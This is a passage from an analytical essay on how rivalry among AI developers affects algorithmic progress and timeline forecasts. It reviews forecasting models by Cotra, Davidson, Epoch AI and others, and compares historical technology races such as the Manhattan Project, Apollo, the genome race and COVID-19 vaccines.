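So duplicated effort is mostly wasted when an idea is almost certain to work, but little of it is wasted when the idea is unlikely to work. A race that led more developers to attempt difficult ideas could therefore have a fairly high λ. This assumes that rivals succeed or fail independently, which understates the waste because their results are often correlated.

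Copying also saves effort, because once one lab has shown that a method works, its rivals can skip the dead ends and spend their time improving it. This is the main reason to expect secrecy to slow a crowded field less than it otherwise would.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Another argument for optimism comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and according to a popular account, the resulting shortage forced DeepSeek to find better algorithms.

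DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. To meet the original export rules, Nvidia had made these chips exchange data more slowly than the unrestricted version, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to hide the delay. They reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. That run used roughly a twelfth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, and V3 scored as well as or better than that model on most tests.

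But the comparison with Llama makes V3 look more impressive than it should. Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses the whole network for every word, while V3 uses about an eighteenth of its network at a time. Ordinary progress at 3x to 6x a year would also have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 in five months.

The broader regression by Mertens and colleagues puts DeepSeek's advantage over small developers at 2.3x, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. Among larger models from major developers, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek used compute about seven times as efficiently as Meta, about as efficiently as Google and only a quarter as efficiently as OpenAI. The OpenAI comparison relies on outside guesses about its compute, and the sample has just 61 models. Still, the regression gives no evidence that DeepSeek was unusually efficient compared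 with labs that had plenty of chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Chinese-made Huawei chips. The export controls probably changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, and some of their methods help everyone. However, software that makes up for a slow chip is much less useful to a lab with fast ones. The evidence that the controls changed the direction of DeepSeek's research is stronger than the evidence that they sped it up.

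### Putting the losses into a model

Secrecy is best modelled as a delay in the spread of findings. Suppose three labs each contribute a third of all useful work and used to share everything. A race immediately doubles their research effort but makes each lab wait six months for the others' findings, the same delay that Google DeepMind reportedly chose. As in the earlier example, λ is 0.5 and effort would have grown 2.3x a year without the race. The table compares each lab's algorithms with those it would have had without a race.

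| Years since the race began | Findings shared at once | Rivals' findings six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 months ahead | 1.1 months behind |
| 2 | 6.0 months ahead | 1.6 months ahead |
| 5 | 8.8 months ahead | 4.8 months ahead |
| Long run | 9.8 months ahead | 5.9 months ahead |

For the first year or so, the labs lose more from secrecy than they gain from the extra effort. In the long run, the six-month delay sets each lab back 3.9 months, since two-thirds of the research happens elsewhere. If leaks cut the delay to three months, the setback falls to about two months. These figures overstate the loss if the labs are mostly discovering the same things, because a lab loses little when the results withheld from it are ones it already has. Full publication, as in Gan's model, would remove the delay.

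λ should account for crowding, but using one fixed λ for the whole field leaves out part of the harm. In the simplest version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where researchers never change problems, competition wastes nothing if the same λ applies to every problem however many people work on it. The loss appears when returns fall faster in crowded areas. A modeller can allow for this by giving the extra effort caused by the race a lower λ than the rest. If that value is 0.3 instead of 0.5, doubling effort multiplies useful work by 1.23 instead of 1.41, and the most time the race can save falls from 9.8 months to 5.9. Lowering λ for *all* effort would be a mistake here because it would also slow the growth expected without the race, and the racing labs would fall behind after little more than two years.

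Haste is easier to model as a reduction in effort. If a tenth of all research goes into repeating rushed work, R falls by 10 percent, and the labs lose at most 1.5 months. Neither λ nor a delay captures the choice of quick projects, which brings some progress forward but reduces later progress. A modeller could instead raise θ, the constant in the research equation, for the first year or two of the race and lower it afterwards.

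## How timeline forecasts represent a race

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Most depend on how fast compute and algorithms will improve, so they include an assumption about how hard developers will compete, even if the forecaster never mentions a race.

| Where the race enters | What the modeller sets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In an extrapolated trend | The past period whose growth will continue | Rivalry may have been weaker or stronger then than it will be |
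| In an assumed rise in investment | When spending speeds up, and by how much | The date or size may be wrong, and rivalry is only one reason to spend more |
| In competitors' choices | The prize, the dangers and the reward for speed | Nobody has measured the reward for speed |

In game-theoretic models like Gan's, competitors' choices determine the pace of research, but Gan had to set the reward for speed so that the model matched a pace taken from another source. The best-known timeline forecasts extrapolate trends, assume a rise in investment, or do both, without modeling competitors.

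### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became an influential forecast of AI timelines. Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. The estimate relied on several guesses at how much compute this would take, called "biological anchors", which were based on quantities such as the computing capacity of a human brain or all the calculations that animal brains performed during evolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assigned a 10 percent probability to every anchor being far too low.

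Cotra then projected how much compute developers would have. Cotra expected chips to get steadily cheaper and algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year. Spending on the largest training run would rise to about $200 billion and then grow by only 3 percent a year. The median forecast was 2053. Rivalry could affect this date only through the past trends used in the projection and through Cotra's judgement of how much companies would be willing to spend.

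*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare these assumptions with what happened. Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the assumed 30 percent. Combined with compute growth of 3.6x a year, this made effective compute grow 10.7x a year.

An error of this kind has a large effect because it compounds. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3 had in 2020, and compute grows 3.6x a year. Developers get there in 17.9 years if algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, and in 11.7 years if they improve by 200 percent a year.

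The evidence suggests that Cotra's estimate was too low because of a measurement problem, rather than because it missed the race that followed ChatGPT. The main source for the 30 percent was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. But the later estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, almost 3x a year, covers 2012 to 2023. Nearly all of that period was before ChatGPT, so language-model algorithms were apparently already improving much faster than Cotra assumed.

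### Davidson's wake-up point

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a more detailed model by Tom Davidson. His target was AGI, which he defined as AI that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that he replaced Cotra's assumption of steady progress in chips and algorithms with equations in which progress depends on research spending. In his model, AI also does part of the research.

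Spending in the model speeds up at what Davidson calls "wake up", when investors and other decision-makers recognise what AI could be worth. He placed it at the point where AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. His *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020, and he estimates that 6 percent is worth about $3 trillion a year.

In Davidson's model, human labour in software research grows by about 20 percent a year before wake-up and 25 percent after it. Annual growth in labour and equipment for hardware research rises from about 4 percent to 17 percent. Davidson based the hardware figure partly on how fast American defence and space research grew after the Second World War, and he looked at wartime munitions when estimating how fast chip production could expand. His estimates therefore draw partly on past rivalries between states, although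 his model does not include competing actors.

The change in software labour is small. Davidson assumed that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for AGI every 2.5 years, and that after wake-up they would do so every 2.2 years. In his simplest version, efficiency depends on cumulative research spending, and each doubling of spending brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If spending had been growing steadily at 20 percent a year and then grows at 25 percent, after five years algorithms are less than six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

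Most of the acceleration comes from larger training runs. After wake-up, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run rises quickly until it reaches a cap. (Davidson describes this as growth of about 3x a year, but the continuous rate he gives, 72 percent, is equivalent to about 2x.) While the share is rising, effective compute in the largest run grows by 4x to 5x a year, and better algorithms account for only about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Once the share stops rising, growth falls to about 2.5x a year, excluding any help from AI in research.

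Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, even though he used the same distribution for how much compute AGI would need. Help from AI systems accounted for about six years of the difference between their best-guess forecasts, and faster growth in spending on training runs accounted for about two. Those two years are the closest his model comes to an effect of racing, but they also reflect what companies would spend because they expect AI to be profitable.

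### Objections to the wake-up

Investment rose sooner than Davidson expected. His central scenario put wake-up in about 2034. His rule of thumb is that automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to GDP. By October 2026, AI revenue had reached an estimated annual rate of $345 billion, so by this rough measure AI was still automating less than 1 percent of these tasks when companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

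In Davidson's defence, his threshold concerns what AI could readily do after up to a year of adjustment, not what businesses already use it for, so AI might have passed 6 percent without much of this showing up in revenue. The single wake-up date is also a simplification, and users can change it in the online version of the model. But OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3x a year after ChatGPT, while software labour in the model grows about 1.3x a year after wake-up. OpenAI is only one company, but the difference suggests that effort at the leading labs grew both sooner and faster than Davidson expected.

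Another objection is to how the model sets the 6 percent threshold. Davidson specifies how much effective compute AI needs for 100 percent of tasks and how much less it needs for 20 percent. The code then extends the same spacing down to easier tasks. In his best guess, full automation takes 10^36 calculations (using 2020 algorithms) and 20 percent takes 10^32. If a user raises the requirement for full automation a thousandfold, to 10^39, but leaves the 20 percent requirement unchanged, the requirement for 5 percent *falls* by a factor of about 12, and wake-up comes roughly two and a half years earlier.

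It is hard to see why harder final tasks should make investors get excited sooner. Davidson links the two ranges by arguing that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20 percent, they are probably close together below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but the user in this example has learned nothing about the easy tasks. Keeping the requirements below 20 percent fixed removes the effect.

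Critics have also questioned how much progress the extra money would buy. Davidson's model sets the duplication parameter λ at 0.7, but one critic argued for a much lower value, because secretive competitors repeat each other's work and a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad. Lowering λ to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 under Davidson's best-guess settings, and by two or three years under settings with faster progress. The reply was that many other industries have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors, so these features don't justify an unusually low value for AI. A λ of 0.1 is extreme, since doubling effort would then speed up research by only 7 percent.

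Davidson accepts that training new researchers and expanding chip production could delay the benefits of extra money. He also thinks hardware research spending could more than double in one jump and then grow more slowly, in which case the smooth rise he assumes would be too gradual.

Finally, the wake-up in Davidson's model never reverses. A shortage of training data could stall AI after it had learned the easy tasks, and disappointed investors might withdraw. Davidson expects that AI able to do 90 percent of cognitive tasks would attract still more investment and soon learn the rest. That seems right at 90 percent, but less convincing if AI stalls at 10 percent.

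The main weakness for studying a race is that the wake-up combines rivalry with the hope of profit. A forecaster can separate their effects only by running the model twice with different guesses about spending, so the difference between the two forecast dates depends on those guesses.

### GATE and the AI Futures Project

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation that people can run online. One part converts any path of investment in dollars into effective compute, allowing for frictions and limits on growth. Another converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The rest covers the wider economy and calculates how much investment is worthwhile given what automation will produce.

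Under GATE's default settings, Epoch AI found that economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. A richer economy can pay for more chips and research, so spending that brings automation sooner also makes later investment easier. A temporary race could therefore have a longer-lasting effect in GATE than in a model where spending follows a set path.

However, GATE has no competing developers. The investment it calculates is closer to what would be best for the economy as a whole, so it is more useful as a baseline without a race. Progress in that baseline could still be fast, because automating much of the economy would be enormously valuable even without rivals. To represent a race, a user would have to enter a higher investment path by hand and, as in Davidson's model, guess how much higher it should be.

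The AI Futures Project estimates when AI could take over coding at a leading AI company by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI system completes half the time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the group guessed serious self-improvement would start at a time horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. The group also makes assumptions about how fast the company's compute and staff will grow, and in its model AI adds to research effort as it improves.

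At the end of 2025, a new version of the group's model forecast full automation of coding a few years later than the model behind its *AI 2027* scenario had, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The members' median dates for automating machine learning engineering range from 2027 to 2030 and reflect further updates in 2026.

A race affects this model's forecast through both the time-horizon trend and the assumed growth in staff and compute. Time horizons began rising faster around 2024, which the Astral Codex Ten post links to models that use more compute while answering. Extrapolating the faster trend assumes that developers will keep finding and paying for improvements of that size. If developers spent more on the earlier improvements because of rivalry, the forecast already includes some of the race's effect, and a user who also raises the staff and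 compute figures to account for the race risks counting that effect twice.

### What slower compute does to algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Its model includes the effect of spending on algorithmic progress, so it also describes what might happen if a race weakened.

They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute and that algorithms improve according to the research equation, with experiment compute as the only research input. In the long run, this gives

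g_Y = γ · (g_C + (λ/β) · g_E)

where g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C that of training compute and g_E that of experiment compute. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

In a simpler forecast, compute would grow more slowly but algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace. If returns to research (λ/β) are 1, compute and algorithms contribute equally, so halving only compute's contribution cuts the growth of the time horizon by a quarter. Including the resulting slowdown in algorithms doubles the cut to one half. By the same reasoning, a race that raises the growth of compute also speeds up algorithmic progress after a delay, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at months while compute is growing this quickly.

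The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, which implied slower growth from about 2028. In this scenario, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. The delay is seven years at 80 percent reliability, because that harder milestone comes later and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. The researchers describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has since raised its planned spending through 2030, so the slowdown may come later than they assumed.

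A partial test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay much the same. Time horizons rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each model balanced size against training data. But the test covered only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

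This test supports the link from training compute to time horizon, but it provides almost no evidence on whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The forecast bases that second link on the research equation and on the exponential growth of both compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025. Staff numbers and revenue also grew quickly, so other explanations would fit the same history.

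Leaving out researchers can also overstate the slowdown. Suppose returns are 1, labour has a third of the weight in research, and labour and compute have been growing equally fast. If compute growth halves while labour keeps growing at the same rate, the time horizon grows 42 percent more slowly instead of 50 percent. Automated researchers could reduce the slowdown further. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out an acceleration driven by software alone, so the delays they project apply only if compute remains the main limit on research.

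### A worked forecast

Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. Compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 15x. The time needed is

T = ln 1000 / ln 15 = 2.55 years

Now suppose that rivalry suddenly intensifies and research effort doubles at once. Effort had been growing 2.3x a year and continues to do so from its new level. The growth of compute for training stays the same. With λ at 0.5, the research equation turns the forecast into

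5^T · [1 + 1.41 · (e^(0.425T) − 1)]^2.59 = 1000

The first term is the growth in compute. The bracket is accumulated useful research relative to today's, and 1.41 (2^0.5) is the effect of doubling effort. The exponent 2.59 is chosen so that algorithms would improve 3x a year without the jump. The solution is 2.33 years.

Doubling research effort brings human-level AI forward by only 2.6 months in this forecast. Algorithms by that time are about six and a half months ahead of where they would have been, but compute accounts for 59 percent of the forecast growth, and extra researchers don't make chips arrive sooner. If the added effort is delayed by a year because the developer has to hire people and wait for chips, human-level AI arrives in 2.39 years, just under two months sooner than it would without the added effort.

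Uncertainty about how much effective compute human-level AI needs affects the forecast more than this gain does. If it needs 2,000 times as much instead of 1,000, the forecast date moves 3.1 months later, which more than cancels the gain. Davidson's range for the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all runs from a factor of about 10 to about 100 million. If effective compute grows 15x a year, crossing that gap would take between 10 months and nearly seven years.

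### Counting the race twice

AI developers have been racing to some degree since at least 2022. If the growth rates in the forecast come from the years since then, the 2.55 years already include the effects of that race. Shortening the forecast to 2.33 years just because developers are racing would then count those effects twice.

To estimate how much the race contributes, the forecaster has to assume a slower trend without it. If compute grew 3x a year instead of 5x, effective compute would grow 9x a year, and the same progress would take 3.1 years. On this assumption, the race shortens the timeline by about seven months, a reduction the original forecast already includes.

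The 3.1-year forecast leaves out the effect on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only research input. Under that assumption, if experiment compute also grows 3x a year instead of 5x, algorithmic progress gradually slows too. With λ still at 0.5, the forecast becomes 3.5 years, which means the race brings human-level AI 11 months closer. But the 3x rate is an assumption, and customer demand may explain most of the growth in total compute, in which case the race has much less effect on the timeline.

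A bonus for racing is justified only for rivalry that is stronger than it was when the data were collected. Growth in research effort is better evidence of stronger rivalry than headlines about a race. Anthropic's compute bill, for example, grew about as fast in the first half of 2026 as it had since 2023, which gives a forecaster no reason to add a bonus. The bill rose faster in the third quarter, but higher prices explain part of that rise, which makes it weaker evidence of extra effort.

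Most of the evidence behind the 3x figure for algorithms predates ChatGPT, so it reflects less of the current race than recent compute trends do. A forecaster might reasonably use a higher figure for recent years. But newer estimates, such as the 6x a year from Ho and colleagues, rely heavily on models from after 2022, so raising them to account for the race would count much of its effect twice.

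### If rivalry weakens

A forecast based on recent trends assumes that developers will go on competing about as hard as they do now. If they might stop, the growth rate should be allowed to change. A simple way to do this is

g = g₀ + m · (g₁ − g₀)

where g₁ is the current logarithmic growth rate of compute, g₀ is the rate without a race, and m is the strength of rivalry. An m of 1 means that rivalry stays as it is, and an m of 0 means that it disappears. The table uses 5x and 3x a year for the two rates, experiment compute as the only research input, and λ at 0.5. The change in growth begins immediately.

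| Strength of rivalry (m) | Growth in compute | Time to 1,000x effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x a year | 3.49 years |
| 0.5 | 3.9x a year | 2.94 years |
| 1 | 5x a year | 2.55 years |
| 1.5 | 6.5x a year | 2.26 years |

In practice, compute growth wouldn't slow immediately, because developers order much of their compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If compute keeps growing 5x for one more year and 3x a year after that, developers need 3.07 years to reach human-level AI, so the end of the race delays it by about six months instead of 11.

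Research effort can fall faster than the supply of chips, since a developer can move existing chips from experiments to serving customers. Suppose that, in the version of the example where effort grows 2.3x a year, effort immediately halves and then resumes that growth, while training compute still grows 5x a year. Human-level AI then arrives after 2.77 years, a delay of 2.6 months, which is about as much time as doubling effort would save.

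If every developer stopped research and training for two weeks and then resumed, the forecast date would be at most two weeks later, and the delay would be shorter if new chips kept arriving during the pause. If a rule shared by all developers held research down for years, the forecast would need a lower growth rate for as long as the rule lasted.

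## What earlier technology races show

Earlier technology races offer some guidance on how much rivalry raised spending, how much sooner the result came, what the money bought, and what happened when the rivalry ended. Old budgets usually show fairly well how much rivalry raised spending. How much sooner the result came is much harder to estimate, because it depends on when the result would have come without a race.

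### The Manhattan Project

The United States built the first atomic bombs partly because it feared that Germany would get there first, but it spent very little on the work at the start. Scientists raised the alarm in 1939, less than a year after German chemists discovered nuclear fission, and the government's first research grant was $6,000. Large-scale funding came only after British physicists calculated in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress.

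The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion over five years (about $22 billion in 2008 dollars), compared with an original estimate of $148 million. In its peak year it accounted for 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP. Congressional leaders approved the money without knowing what it was for.

More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bombs. The project's managers paid for both fuels at once because they didn't know which production method would work.

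Germany largely dropped out of the race for an atomic bomb in 1942, when its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the remaining research to civilians. The Americans did not learn how far behind Germany was until late 1944, when an intelligence mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, soon left the American project, but the others carried on at full speed and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. In the patent-race models, a leader slows down when its rival gives up. The United States did not, but it was still at war with Japan and had nearly finished the bomb.

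The war makes it hard to say how much of the money was spent because of the race. The United States might have wanted a bomb even if Germany had never tried to build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952, but these dates don't show how much time the race saved, because both countries already knew that a bomb would work and Soviet spies had passed on American designs.

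Stine notes that funding fell as quickly as it had risen. Competition with a new rival, the Soviet Union, soon revived the effort. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Wartime research beyond the bomb

The atomic bomb was only one part of American wartime research. Between 1940 and 1945, a new federal agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The contracts covered radar, penicillin, rockets, early computing and other fields. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) found that at the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

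To measure the lasting effect, they divided patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patenting in the 1940s the agency had paid for. Patenting in the funded and unfunded clusters had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters without such funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell briefly, and by 1960 was ten times its prewar level.

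The earlier calculation that a one-year jump in research effort has little lasting effect assumes that effort then returns to its old path. In these clusters, effort stayed above that path as new firms and inventors moved in. The growth benefited from further federal money but did not depend on it. A temporary AI race could have a similar effect if the people and companies it attracts stay in the field.

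Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other counties. But American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies the agency had funded, which suggests the country gained overall, though war damage abroad may explain part of the difference. A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that the federal government had funded almost no research outside agriculture before the war. An extra billion dollars probably changes less in a field that already receives tens of billions.

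### Apollo

Apollo is the clearest case of rivalry raising a research budget. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States set up NASA the next year. Congress funded a Moon landing only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, according to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on the space race's economic effects. By Stine's count, Apollo itself cost $19.4 billion over 14 years, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Its spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project's.

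The time saved is less clear. At the end of 1959, NASA's ten-year plan put a crewed landing some time after 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Compared with that plan, the race may have saved as little as two years. But President Eisenhower had been unwilling to pay for a landing, and NASA itself existed because of Sputnik. Without the Soviet Union as a rival, Americans might have reached the Moon decades later or not at all.

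Apollo's budget mostly paid companies to design and build equipment, with a third going to the Saturn V rockets alone. NASA's contractors employed 30,500 people on its work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, while universities supplied only 1.7 percent of the 1965 workforce. Contractors could grow this fast because the country already had large aircraft and electronics industries, whereas AI developers have no similar pool of workers to hire from.

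American officials knew more about their rival than the Manhattan Project's managers had known about theirs, but not enough to be sure they were ahead. The Soviet Union committed to a Moon landing only in 1964, and its N1 rocket later failed in all four of its launches. By the spring of 1968, American intelligence analysts thought a Soviet landing was unlikely before 1970. NASA's budget had been falling for two years by then because most of the expensive development was over, and by the mid-1970s it was less than half its peak. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody returned in the next half-century.

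Kantor and Whalley asked whether this research made the wider economy more productive. NASA chose firms that were already good at what it needed, so a simple comparison would mislead. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space programme required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the technical terms in those reports, to find the industries in each county that had the right skills before the race began. Finally, they compared the growth of those industries with that of others across 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

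*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) concludes that the space race had modest economic effects. Employment and output in the industries it favoured grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others, but neighbouring industries and counties had no measurable gains, and the favoured firms grew without becoming more productive. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026). In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that the space race sped up the development of existing ideas but did not necessarily produce advances in knowledge.

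That finding is about Apollo's value as economic policy. A race could reach its goal many years early and still do little for local factories. The method also can't detect benefits that reached the whole country at once. For example, NASA was one of the first large buyers of integrated circuits, and if its orders made chips cheaper for everyone, a comparison between counties would miss the gain. According to the 2023 working paper, its estimates of spillovers are probably too low because they leave out universities, NASA's own research centres and everything outside manufacturing.

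The wartime research that Gross and Sampat studied was also applied, and they found large, lasting effects, so the contrast is probably not due to applied engineering spreading less than basic science. Part of the difference may come from what each pair of economists measured, since a county can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive. The wartime contracts also covered a much wider range of technologies, many with obvious civilian uses.

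### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The race to read human DNA is a closer parallel to AI in that a private company set the pace. American agencies began the Human Genome Project in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. By May 1998 the project had spent $1 billion and sequenced about 4 percent of the genome, having put most of its early work into mapping, according to *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002). That month Craig Venter, a former government scientist, announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the whole genome in three years for $300 million.

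Celera planned to break the entire genome into random fragments, sequence them all, and use a computer to fit the overlapping pieces together. The public project had rejected this "shotgun" approach for the human genome as too error-prone. It preferred to map the genome first and then produce a nearly perfect sequence section by section.

The public project responded within days. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge to $330 million, and the centre took on a third of the work. Francis Collins, who led the project, kept the goal of a near-perfect sequence but added an earlier goal of a rough draft covering 90 percent of the genome. He also concentrated the work in five centres, which did 85 percent of it, and bought the same new sequencing machines as Celera. The machines' maker belonged to Celera's parent company, whose president later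 said that Celera's launch "set off an arms race and we were in the arms business".

| Public project's plan | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before Celera | None planned | 2005 |
| Autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

Smaglik's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described the new plan as a response to the private effort. The people involved disagreed about how much difference Celera made. In 1999, the Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* announced that the date of the draft had moved up again. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule*, the project's leaders credited the efficiency of their pilot work, while some researchers credited the race. John Sulston, the Sanger Centre's director, denied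 that Celera had sped the project up much. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reported that Bob Waterston, who ran one of the five main centres, credited both the new machines and Celera's announcement.

Celera probably deserves only part of the credit. The machines were ready in January 1998, before Celera existed, and their maker expected them to ensure the project met its old 2005 deadline. Collins had already discussed faster methods with his main centres in December 1997. When Celera made its announcement, the Wellcome Trust was already considering a request from the Sanger Centre for money to go faster, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

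Celera most plausibly influenced the rough draft, which the public project had no plan to publish until it had a competitor. Some of the project's scientists had proposed a faster, slightly less accurate approach years earlier, but Collins had turned it down. The project finished the sequence two years ahead of its original 2005 target. The race may have saved more time than that, since Collins had worried that the project would miss the target, or less, since the new machines would have helped even without a rival.

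Celera also depended on its competitor, the public project, which released its data within 24 hours. Celera could add these data to its own, but the public scientists could not use Celera's. AI developers try to deny their rivals this advantage when they stop publishing.

Public work on the human genome continued after the race with Celera ended. Both sides published drafts in February 2001 and Celera stopped sequencing, but the public project's budget was still rising in 2002, and it finished in 2003. Apollo had mainly been about beating the Soviet Union, whereas doctors and biologists wanted the genome regardless of who sequenced it first.

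### What Celera's rights cost later research

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured a drawback of bringing in a private competitor. Celera was the first to sequence 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total. Companies needed a licence from Celera to use these genes commercially until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects health or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3 percent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

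Part of the gap existed because the public project had targeted the most promising genes first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after Celera lost its rights, and compared genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. She concludes that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Several years later, researchers still knew less about the genes that Celera had held for an extra year.

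These results don't show that the race did more harm than good. Williams takes Celera's entry as given and notes that if it sped up sequencing, genome research as a whole would have happened sooner. The loss affected 6 percent of genes, while an earlier draft helped people working on all the others. A secret AI training method could do more damage, because no public project has promised to rediscover it within two years.

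### COVID-19 vaccines

Public money and parallel work probably did more than the often-cited race between drug companies to make COVID-19 vaccine development the fastest in history. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, a common benchmark for speed, had taken about four years.

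In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to six vaccine developers, choosing two for each of three technologies. Much of the money let companies overlap steps they would normally do in sequence, such as building up production before they knew whether a vaccine worked. Suppose that preparing a factory takes six months and costs $500 million, and the vaccine has a 50 percent chance of success. Starting early wastes $250 million on average, but if the vaccine works, people get it six months sooner. Few companies would take that risk alone, because most of the benefit goes to the public. A government can pay for the early start whether or not companies are racing.

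Comparing Pfizer's and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccines is a small test of what public research money added. Moderna received about $955 million from the American government for development. Pfizer took no American development money, though the government had agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of its vaccine if it succeeded, and its partner BioNTech received German funding. The United States authorised Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. A large company with a guaranteed buyer apparently didn't need help with research costs to move quickly. Moderna, which had never sold a product, could hardly have paid for a trial with 30,000 people by itself.

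The effect of rivalry between the vaccine companies is harder to measure. The world needed billions of doses, so several companies could win, and coming second mattered much less than in a patent race. The study by Bryan, Lemus and Marshall covered which projects companies chose, not how fast they worked. Other causes would have shortened the timetable even without a race. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, and high infection rates in late 2020 allowed the trials to produce results quickly.

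Rivalry between states mainly affected when COVID-19 vaccines were approved. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after testing it on 76 people and before its large trial had begun, so the announcement came earlier but the evidence did not. An AI developer could similarly claim to have reached human-level AI, or release a system, before anyone had tested it properly.

Interest in mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had made, faded with the pandemic. Moderna's revenue fell from about $19 billion in 2022 to less than $7 billion in 2023. In August 2025, the American government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

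### The race for intelligent computers in the 1980s

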